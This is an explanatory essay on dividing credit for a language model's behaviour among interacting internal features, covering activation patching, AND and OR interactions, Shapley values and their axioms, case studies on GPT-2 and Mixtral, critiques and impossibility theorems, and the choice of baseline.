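# Dividing credit for a model's behaviour among interacting internal features

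## Features inside a model and the question of credit

Attribution means assigning each part of a neural network a number for its share in some behaviour. When the parts lie inside the network, this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a model does by the computations it runs. A language model uses thousands of internal units to finish a sentence correctly. Some of them carry the same information as others, and some have an effect only in combination. Researchers want to know how much each unit contributed, partly to predict what will happen when they change or remove it. The numbers also show whether a behaviour depends on a few units or many, which may affect how easily it breaks and how easily someone could tamper with it.

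If we estimate each unit's share of an effect by switching off that unit alone and measuring how much the effect shrinks, the shares of interacting units can add up to twice the total effect, or to zero.

### Components and features

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, to which layer after layer then adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one step of it as

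z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z(l) is the stream at one token after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token is as the next one.

An *attention head* moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so each can count as a separate contributor. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* works on one token at a time. It passes the token's vector through a set of nonlinear artificial neurons and adds the result back to the stream.

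Heads and MLP layers are components, parts of the architecture. They are often too coarse for questions about concepts, and single neurons are no better. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to recover those directions. It learns to rewrite an activation vector x as

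x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) says how strongly that direction is active. Training penalises activity, so only a few of the f's differ from zero on any input. Each pair of direction and activation is a *feature*. Bricken and colleagues focused on a run that split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. They took no position on whether a model is really made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description. Credit among features is therefore always credit among units that an analyst has picked.

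### A behaviour as one number

Dividing credit for a behaviour requires a way to measure the behaviour. The standard example, and the source of much later evidence, is *indirect object identification* (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that does not repeat. The paper measured the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

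Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures. A component that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the difference. The difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, which suits a method that assigns partial credit. Probability is a worse measure because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can rise only because an intervention has lowered the wrong name's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

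### Removing and restoring

*Ablation* replaces the activation of a feature or component with a substitute value, called the *baseline*, and measures how the behaviour changes. The baseline may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from another prompt, and the choice can change the result.

When the stand-in comes from another prompt, the experiment can run in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which does not. For IOI, the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence with three unrelated names. *Noising* runs the model on the clean prompt and pastes in one activation from the corrupted run, to see what breaks. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted prompt and pastes in one clean activation, to see what that restores. Either way, the experiment detects only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give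 the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" reveals the components that handle the landmark. Components that respond to the sentence being in English do the same thing on both prompts, so they get no credit, however much the answer depends on them.

Noising and denoising each measure one feature's effect against a single background. A fuller description covers every background. Let N be the set of features under study, and call any subset S a *coalition*. The *value function* v(S) is the measured behaviour when the features in S stay in place and baselines replace the rest. The intact model's behaviour is v(N), the behaviour with every feature replaced by its baseline is v(∅), and the quantity to divide is v(N) − v(∅).

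Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) built such a function for SAE features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. To test a coalition S, they subtracted the contributions of the features among those 16 that were outside S, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. Sixteen features make 65,536 coalitions, so they measured a sample of 384.

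In this notation, noising feature i measures v(N) − v(N without i), and denoising it measures v({i}) − v(∅). The match is exact for features at the same point in the model, but it can fail for parts that work in series. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Pasting the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already contains the head's work, so denoising credits the neuron with the effect of the whole circuit. If the neuron stays in place while a baseline replaces the head, the neuron gets a corrupted input and "Prize" disappears.

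### The AND game and the OR game

Two features, A and B, are enough to show where dividing credit fails. In the AND game, the behaviour appears (v = 1) only when both features are present. In the OR game, it appears when at least one is present. In an additive game, included for comparison, each feature contributes half.

| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(A alone) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
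| v(B alone) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising effect of each feature | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Denoising effect of each feature | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Every column has 1 unit of behaviour to divide. In the AND game, noising assigns 2 units of credit in total, since removing either feature destroys all of the behaviour. Denoising assigns none, since restoring one feature has no effect while the other is still corrupted. In the OR game, noising assigns none and denoising assigns 2. The shares are correct only in the additive game, where the two procedures agree.

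The last row of the table gives the *interaction* between A and B, v(both) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither), which is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. It is positive when the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. A negative interaction is called *redundancy*, because one feature can partly substitute for the other. In each column, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same identity holds between a single component and the rest of a transformer. Researchers usually rank components by noising, so published rankings already include interactions.

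The residual stream adds its inputs, but the effects of features fail to add because later layers pass the sum through nonlinear steps, where the effect of one contribution can depend on what else is in the stream. Ma and colleagues show that if everything after the chosen layer were affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the effects of the features would add exactly.

### Both games inside GPT-2 small

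The IOI circuit contains both patterns. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, with help from induction heads and previous token heads. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to turn the name mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", to the output. This chain resembles an AND game, because the name movers cannot select the right name without the signal. Two negative name movers push the output away from the right answer. The last class, the backup name mover heads, resembles an OR game, because these heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed. Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

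Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing a whole group of heads and examining the model again. Ranking heads one at a time would not have revealed them. This is largely why others treat the circuit as the closest thing to a known right answer in a real language model. However, a targeted search by the same researchers showed that the circuit is incomplete, because removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

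Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked systematically for the two games among the connections between components. They ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small with noising and with denoising, and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. On IOI, the OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically joined different functions, which is what one would expect if the labels are meaningful. The method assumes that the two searches return circuits of comparable size. When one circuit is much larger, additive connections get the wrong label.

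### Correlation and interaction

Two features interact when their combined effect on a behaviour differs from the sum of their separate effects. This is easily confused with correlation, which means that the features tend to be active on the same inputs. Watching the model run is enough to detect correlation, but finding an interaction requires an intervention.

Suppose two features fire on exactly the same prompts, and one adds 1 to the logit difference while the other adds 2. Their activations are perfectly correlated, but if removing both lowers the logit difference by 3, their effects don't interact. Now suppose two features fire independently, each on a random half of the prompts, and the behaviour needs both. Their activations are uncorrelated, but their effects interact as in the AND game.

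Measurements also suggest that features can be active together without interacting much. The 16 features that Ma and colleagues selected on each prompt were all active together by construction. Yet in one setting, subject–verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B, summing their individual effects left only about 2% of the variation in behaviour unexplained on the median prompt. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that multiply features together, so that "star" and "coffee" can jointly produce a direction for "Starbucks" that neither has alone. The strength of the learned products had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary covariance of SAE features. These products help to reconstruct an activation, which is different from changing a behaviour, so the result supports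 the distinction between co-occurrence and interaction but does not measure interactions in v.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sorts SAE features into 814 clusters based only on which features fired on which samples. The features in such a cluster may duplicate one another, have an effect only in combination, or have effects that add.

### What "responsible" can mean

Noising tests whether a feature is *necessary* for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it while everything else is intact. Denoising tests whether the feature is *sufficient*, meaning that restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Current tools follow this interpretation. For example, the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. Both features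 are necessary but not sufficient in the AND game, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR game.

The preference for necessity has a philosophical origin. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research assumes the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation, in which a cause is, roughly, something without which the effect would not have happened. The theory has a well-known problem with overdetermination. If two sparks land on dry grass and either would have lit it, removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so on a simple version of the theory neither spark caused it. Noising an OR game likewise identifies no cause.

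Necessity is the right notion for someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing one feature, and sufficiency for someone who wants to produce it by restoring one. Neither determines each feature's share of the credit, because the shares must add up to v(N) − v(∅) in every game. With two features, the average of the noising and denoising effects meets this requirement. This average is the two-player case of the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's marginal effect over all orders of adding contributors. It gives each feature ½ in both the AND game and the OR game, so the shares don't distinguish the two games, even though removing one feature destroys the behaviour in the AND game and changes nothing in the OR game.

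## The Shapley value and its axioms

Averaging the noising and denoising effects works for two features but fails for three, because it ignores the coalitions between the empty one and the full one. In a simplified version of the name-copying circuit, A carries the signal about the repeated name, B is a name mover and C is its backup. The behaviour appears (v = 1) when A is present with B, C or both. Removing A from the intact model destroys the behaviour, removing B or C alone changes nothing, and no feature restores it by itself. The average is therefore ½ for A and 0 for B and C, which leaves half of the behaviour unassigned.

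Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published a general solution in 1953 for players who share the proceeds of cooperation. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure: put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change that its arrival causes. The *Shapley value* of a player is its average credit over all orders. For feature i among n features,

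φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

In the circuit above, A makes the behaviour appear whenever B or C comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. B does so only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The shares for A, B and C are therefore ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, which add up to 1.

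### The axioms and why they allow only one division

The usual justification for the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal shares if they make the same change to every coalition that contains neither.
- *Null player*: a feature that changes no coalition's value gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if v is the sum of two games, each feature's share in v is the sum of its shares in those games.

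The proof breaks a game into simple pieces called *unanimity games*. The unanimity game on a group of features T has value 1 for coalitions that contain all of T and 0 for all others, so it is an AND game among the members of T. If we multiply this game by a constant c, the null player axiom gives 0 to every feature outside T. Symmetry gives the members of T equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to c, so each member gets c/|T|.

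Every game is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way, apart from the constant v(∅). To find the amounts, start with single features, whose amounts are v({i}) − v(∅). The amount for a pair is whatever part of the pair's value the two single amounts don't account for. The amount for a triple is what the single features and pairs inside it leave over, and so on. In general,

Δ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S),

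where the sum runs over all subsets S of T, including T itself. Game theorists call Δ(T) the *Harsanyi dividend* of T. For a pair, it is the interaction that the previous section defined. Additivity lets us add up the shares from the pieces, which leaves no freedom:

φ(i) = Σ Δ(T)/|T|, over all groups T that contain i.

The average over orders gives the same result, because in a unanimity game the last member to arrive causes the whole change, and every member is equally likely to arrive last. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend the dividend formula to newcomers as the more intuitive definition.

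The dividends also explain why the features get the same shares in the AND game and the OR game. In the AND game, the only dividend is 1 for the pair, and each feature gets half of it. In the OR game, each feature has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1, so each feature gets 1 − ½ = ½. Telling the two games apart requires an index that reports pairs separately.

### Changing an axiom

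Several other methods give up one of the axioms. Applied to the circuit with a backup, they produce these shares:

| Method | Axiom given up | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | none | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅙ | 1 |
| Banzhaf | efficiency | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ | 1¼ |
| Weighted Shapley, A has double weight | symmetry | ⅚ | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, B always before C | symmetry | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |

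The *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a feature's marginal effect over all coalitions with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to each coalition size. The Banzhaf value is therefore the feature's average marginal effect when each of the others is independently present with probability one half. When an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two old ones. However, the values generally don't add up to the total, and rescaling them until they do breaks additivity.

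*Weighted Shapley values* split each dividend in proportion to weights the analyst chooses. A larger weight doesn't always mean a larger share. With weights of 3 and 1, the heavier feature gets ¾ in the AND game but only ¼ in the OR game, because it takes ¾ of the negative dividend.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* average over only some of the orders. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a version that admits only orders in which causes come before their effects. They consider this version significantly limited because its results depend on how much the analyst already knows about the causal structure. A transformer's architecture supplies part of that knowledge, since earlier layers can influence later ones but not the reverse. The Owen value also restricts the orders, admitting only those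 that keep the members of each predefined group together.

The economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value from a different set of axioms: efficiency, symmetry and *monotonicity*. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) sets out this derivation. Monotonicity requires that if a feature's marginal effect on every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its share must be at least as large too. Additivity and the null player axiom then follow from these three axioms.

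Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used a version of this result in 2017 to justify SHAP, a popular tool that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs. They claimed that symmetry followed from their other conditions and so was unnecessary. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample. The problem is easy to see with a method that credits each feature with its marginal effect in one fixed order. This method is efficient and monotonic, but in an AND game it gives all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

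### The cost of computing it

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n components. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small form 4,096 coalitions, and the model's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³. A general shortcut is unlikely. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) cites a proof that the problem is #P-complete even for weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. #P-complete problems are among the hardest counting problems.

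Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value by running Shapley's procedure on a random sample of orders. For each order, the researcher starts with every feature at its baseline, restores the features one by one, and records how much the behaviour changes at each step. A feature's estimated share is the average of its recorded changes. The changes within each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy the efficiency axiom however few orders are sampled.

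The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the AND game, each order credits a feature with either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is ½. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders, and lowering it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 100 orders require about 14,000 evaluations of v, and each evaluation is usually an average over many prompts. This may be enough to find a few dominant heads, but ranking many small contributors is much harder because the error must be smaller than the gaps between them.

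SHAP can instead use regression. Among all additive functions that match v exactly on the empty and the full coalition, the one with the smallest weighted squared error on the other coalitions has the Shapley values as its coefficients. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. Fitting the function to a sample of coalitions therefore gives an estimate of the Shapley values.

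Approximating Shapley values can change how features are ranked. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values for decision trees they trained on six small datasets with yes-or-no features. SHAP put all the features in the right order in 113 of 3,200 cases, or 3.5%. This is a strict measure, since a swap between two nearly equal features counts as an error, but about 30% of the cases had more than eight wrongly ordered pairs.

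### Shares for heads, neurons and experts

With few enough players, researchers can avoid estimation altogether. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divided the work of a single attention head among three players: its queries, keys and values. A head computes a query at the token that receives information, and a key and a value at every token it can draw on. The match between the query and each key determines how much the head draws from that token, and the values are the content that it moves. For each coalition, Saurez and colleagues took the channels in the coalition from the clean prompt and the rest from the corrupted prompt. They then measured how far the head's output pointed in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Eight coalitions per head give the exact result. For the query channel Q,

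φ(Q) = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)].

In the IOI circuit, queries had the largest share of the credit in the name mover heads, and keys had the largest share in the S-inhibition heads. The result for the name movers fits the earlier causal account, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. However, the value function here is the geometry of one head's output, so the shares don't directly measure effects on the model's answer.

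Larger networks need sampling or another approximation. An early example was Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which scored the units of image classifiers by their contribution to performance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to other architectures and to outputs with many dimensions, such as the pixels of a generated image. Its method, Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, disables combinations of units and estimates each unit's Shapley value from the results.

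The first experiments used small networks with 200 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits either with or without a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, most neurons had almost no share in the accuracy. Removing the 40 neurons with the largest shares reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, the shares were more even, and removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. The shares also contained information that the weights did not, since in networks with about 50 neurons and no penalty, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its share.

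Dixit and colleagues then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks among them for each token. They estimated shares for all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and recall of capital cities. One expert in the first layer stood out on every task. Removing it caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

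In a further test, they ranked the experts by their shares in arithmetic and removed some of them while the model solved school maths problems, which it normally got right about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert did about as much damage, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. This is good evidence that the ranking separates important experts from unimportant ones, even on a task that wasn't used to build it. The test doesn't check whether credit is divided correctly within the top group.

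All of these studies had to choose a value function, and the axioms don't restrict that choice. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) is an extreme case. Bouchaffra ran GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 maths problems, recorded which positions each head attended to most, and defined the value of a group of heads as the joint entropy of those positions, a measure of how much they vary. This value doesn't depend on the model's answers, so a head that attended to positions at random would have high entropy and could get a large share of the credit without helping the model at all.

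The paper also makes a sign error in the dividends. Its general formula is standard, but its formula for pairs has the opposite sign. Suppose two heads always attend to the same positions, so that each has entropy h and the pair also has entropy h. The Shapley value of each is h/2, but the paper's scoring rule gives each 3h/2, for a total of three times the available entropy. Separately, nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer have a reported dividend of about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. The estimate would take this value if every problem produced a different attention pattern in every head, so it probably reflects the sample size more than any redundancy between heads.

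The scores still had some use for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38. When Bouchaffra removed fewer than about 12% of the heads, random choice sometimes did better. But success at pruning doesn't show that the scores are Shapley values, or that they measure credit for a behaviour.

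### Whether additivity and efficiency suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms make sense for dividing money but not necessarily for explaining a model. They object mainly to additivity, since they see little meaning in the sum of two games, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other divisions become possible, such as giving every null player 0 and dividing the total equally among the rest.

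Researchers who study language models usually average the logit difference over prompts. Additivity guarantees that they can compute shares for each logit and each prompt separately and then combine them. Without it, the result could depend on whether they averaged before or after dividing the credit.

The uniqueness of the Shapley value also depends less on additivity than the objection suggests. Young's derivation doesn't assume additivity, and *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that the axioms need only apply to the game in question, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these, not to unrelated games.

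Kumar and colleagues also give an example in which the shares seem uninformative. Suppose a model multiplies its inputs together, and the inputs are independent with an average of 0. If any input is missing, the expected output is 0, so only the full coalition has any value. With d inputs, each input gets 1/d of the output, however large or small that input is. For the inputs 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and both get ½.

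An equal split of the credit is correct for this game, which measures the effect of replacing inputs with 0, because replacing either input removes the whole output. The split is a poor guide to which input to adjust, since adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by only 1%.

Kumar and colleagues begin their objection to the efficiency axiom with an example by the philosopher Peter Lipton. In a species of beetle, either of two mutations makes the wings grow long, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton holds that people prefer to cite the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among the temperature and the two mutations conflicts with how people explain things.

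The game for a beetle with both mutations is the same as the one for the circuit with a backup. The temperature gets ⅔ and each mutation gets ⅙, so the ranking agrees with people's preference. But one can't tell from the ⅔ that the temperature is necessary; the way to find that out is to measure the noising effect directly. Efficiency matters only for dividing a total, and Sundararajan and Najmi accordingly treat it as part of framing the attribution problem.

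### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can give credit to features that play no role in a prediction. They use a classifier that takes three binary inputs and outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. The value of a coalition of inputs is the average output when those inputs keep their actual values and the others vary freely.

For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva call x₃ irrelevant because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee that output, but x₃ has a Shapley value of ⅛. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Here x₁ is relevant because x₁ and x₂ form a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, but x₁ has a Shapley value of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs and proves that irrelevant inputs can rank above relevant ones.

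The calculations are correct, but they don't violate the null player axiom. In the first case, x₃ changes the value of some coalitions. When x₁ is free to vary, fixing x₃ = 1 raises the average output from ½ to ¾. In the second case, the result is zero because x₁'s positive and negative contributions cancel. Fixing x₁ raises the average output by ¼ if x₂ is already fixed, and lowers it by ¼ if x₃ is already fixed.

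The disagreement is about the value function, and the critics have moved toward this view. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole approach fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traced the problems to the value functions in use, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems to those functions alone. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the average output with a value function based on logical guarantees.

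The simplest function of this kind equals 1 if the coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1), only x₁ and x₂ together guarantee it, so they get ½ each and x₃ gets 0. For (1, 1, 1), a coalition guarantees the prediction if it contains x₂ and at least one of x₁ and x₃, as in the earlier circuit with a backup. The shares are ⅔ for x₂ and ⅙ for each of the others. This function removes both anomalies, but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* finds that the functions it proposes are at least as hard to compute as the old ones.

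Researchers who study a network's internals may want to keep some of the credit that these critics reject. For example, a backup head gets a share of ⅙ for the work it does when the main head is removed.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise the most general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether someone who knows only a feature's attribution can tell how the model responds to small changes in that feature. An example from Kumar and colleagues shows the difficulty. A model with one input computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the input's Shapley value there is 2. The output peaks at x = 1, so a larger x would lower it, though a user might infer the opposite from the Shapley value.

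The theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline, which is the efficiency axiom. Linearity here is narrower than Shapley's additivity. It requires only that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

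The theorem also needs two assumptions about the feature and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and the baseline distribution puts some probability in the part of the interval outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each local behaviour that the user wants to distinguish, it contains every model that behaves this way near the input, regardless of the other features, and is continuous and piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size typically satisfy this.

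Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who relies on the attribution to choose between any two local behaviours of a model, such as rising and falling. They measure the user's success by the probability of a correct choice under each behaviour, in the worst case over all models. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the total a coin flip achieves.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Two models can have the same value at x while one rises there and the other falls. Bending each model far away from x can make their averages over the baseline equal. Their attributions are then identical, although the models move in opposite directions near x. The first assumption ensures that bending a model changes its average, and the second ensures that the bent models belong to the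 class.

A worst case over all possible models might not matter for ordinarily trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients often did better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

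These results concern small changes to inputs, while Shapley studies of internal features usually compare a feature's actual activation with a baseline. Features that are only on or off don't satisfy the first assumption. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, a Shapley share doesn't determine what removing a feature will do, because the AND and OR games give identical shares to features whose removal has opposite consequences. The theorem also bears directly on steering, in which someone turns an internal activation up or down by degrees. A share based on ablation may not predict the effect of a slight adjustment.

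Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model enough times to answer it. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a small change to any of ten features can noticeably alter the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For internal features, the equivalent is to make the intervention of interest and measure the result.

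*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which means roughly that equally good models can differ in which feature matters more. The limit therefore mainly affects people who want one ranking to hold across many trained models, and matters less to those who study a single fixed network.

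Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can be used to answer every question about a class of models if and only if those models have no interactions. They present interactions as the common cause of the failures that Bilodeau and colleagues and Huang and Marques-Silva found. Their result also suggests a practical check, fitting a purely additive model to see whether it predicts as well as the original. Ma and colleagues' results on subject–verb agreement are nearly additive, so they come close to passing this check. A feature's Shapley value, noising effect and denoising effect should be nearly equal in that setting, but they can differ widely in a circuit with backup heads.

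## What replaces a removed feature

Many of the arguments over Shapley values are about the value function, which depends on what replaces a missing feature. A neural network can't run with a gap in its input or activations, so a baseline has to fill it. The choice of baseline determines how much credit is divided and can also change which features get it.

Consider a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6. If the baseline is (0, 0), the output stays at 0 unless both inputs are present. This is an AND game worth 6, so each input gets 3. If the baseline is (1, 1), the value is 1 with neither input present, 2 with only x₁, 3 with only x₂, and 6 with both. The shares are then

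φ(1) = ½(2 − 1) + ½(6 − 3) = 2,

φ(2) = ½(3 − 1) + ½(6 − 2) = 3.

The credits in the second division add up to 5 because the baseline already produces an output of 1. Both divisions are correct, but the first explains why the output is 6 rather than 0, and the second explains why it is 6 rather than 1.

The interaction also depends on the baseline. For this product it equals (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values. It is 6 for the baseline (0, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and −1 for (1, 4), so the same two inputs can look complementary or redundant. Switching to a gradient method doesn't remove the problem. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients gives the same shares as the Shapley value for products of this kind.

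A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore suggest that a bank explaining a rejected loan application could use a baseline that matches the applicant in age and other fixed characteristics, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

### Three Shapley values for one model

Sundararajan and Najmi compare three value functions that researchers had used under the same name:

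- *Baseline Shapley* takes the missing features from one fixed baseline.
- *Random Baseline Shapley* averages the result over many baselines, typically examples from the training data.
- *Conditional Shapley* averages the model's output only over examples that agree with the actual input on the features in the coalition: v(S) = E[f(x′) | x′ agrees with x on S].

The second and third coincide if the features are statistically independent. To compare the methods, Sundararajan and Najmi apply the axioms to the model f instead of the game v. Their *dummy* axiom, for example, requires that a feature gets zero credit if f does not depend on it. This is stronger than the null player axiom, because such a feature can still change a coalition's value if v depends on correlations in the data.

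Subject to some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further axioms. The first is that changing a feature's units doesn't change its share, so a temperature gets the same share in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its share. Averaging over baselines preserves these properties, though symmetry then requires a symmetric distribution of baselines. Conditional Shapley is guaranteed to satisfy only the axiom about units.

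The failure of linearity in Sundararajan and Najmi's example is less serious than it looks, because the set of players changes partway through. One function depends only on x and another only on y. They divide credit for each function with its own feature as the only player, then divide credit for the sum between both features. If both features are players throughout, the conditional shares add up, because conditional averages do. The remaining disagreement is about whether a feature may get credit for a function that does not depend on it.

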